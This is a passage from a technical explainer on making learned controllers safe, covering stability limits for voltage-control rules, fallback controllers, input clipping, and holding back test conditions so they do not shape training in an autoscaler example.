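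Real controllers act in steps, so the rule must not be too steep either. With one bus and X = 0.5, a rule with slope k multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5k at each step. The slope has to stay below 2/X, which is 4 here, for the error to shrink. A slope of 3 multiplies the error by −0.5, so it halves and changes sign, while a slope of 5 multiplies it by −1.5, so it grows.

*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) trains networks within such limits and reports that training without them can produce unstable controllers. Optimizing the limits, instead of using the same safe value everywhere, lowered the average cost by about 5 per cent. The learned controllers also had a cost about 18 per cent lower than the best linear rule. These figures don't measure how much the monotonicity requirement raises the cost, which would take a comparison with an unconstrained controller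 that happens to be stable.

The proof needs only the sum in the bracket to be positive, not each term. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) therefore requires buses that can communicate with each other to meet the condition only as a group, which allows more kinds of rule.

### Limiting the inputs

If a controller fails only in some conditions, an engineer can use a fallback in those conditions and the controller in all others. This is often the quickest repair. If a property has been proved for only part of the input range, using the controller only there can make the proof cover every decision it makes. The repair helps little if the conditions left to the fallback are common, as they probably would be for Aurora.

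Clipping the inputs is riskier. If the controller was tested up to 4,000 requests per second, passing it 4,000 whenever the load is higher keeps its input within the tested range. But at a real load of 6,000, it would run about two thirds of the servers needed.

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) use data from the fallback controller's interventions to retrain the learned controller, changing it as little as possible, so that the fallback intervenes less often.

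### What to hold back

Passing a test of a requirement is weaker evidence once that requirement has shaped the training. The controller may have learned to handle the kinds of run that the training search produced and still fail on others. A proof doesn't have this problem, because it covers every input in its range however the network was trained. But neither passing a test nor proving the requirement can show that it was badly chosen.

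Several things are therefore worth keeping out of training:

- **Some requirements.** If the recovery deadline is part of the reward, limits on oscillation, rejected requests and total server-hours can stay out of it. A stricter version of the same deadline is a poor choice, because the controller will tend to do well on both or badly on both.
- **Some conditions.** For the autoscaler, these should be whole weeks of traffic, since neighbouring minutes are too similar for a random split to be a real test. Yang and colleagues trained Canopy on links with constant bandwidth and tested it on links with changing bandwidth, with buffers half and two and a half times the training size. This is better evidence than the share of decisions the verifier could prove, which measures the property that training rewarded.
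- **Some failures and a search method.** If training used sudden jumps in load, the final test can use gradual climbs or repeated waves, and a different search program.

A held-back test also becomes less reliable each time it is reused. If a bad controller has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a team that retrains and retests up to ten times has about a 40 per cent chance that at least one bad version passes. The team should record how often it has used each held-back set and replace the set after a few attempts. It can then add the old set to the past counterexamples as a regression test, in which a failure shows that an old fault has returned but a pass is only weak evidence that the controller works.
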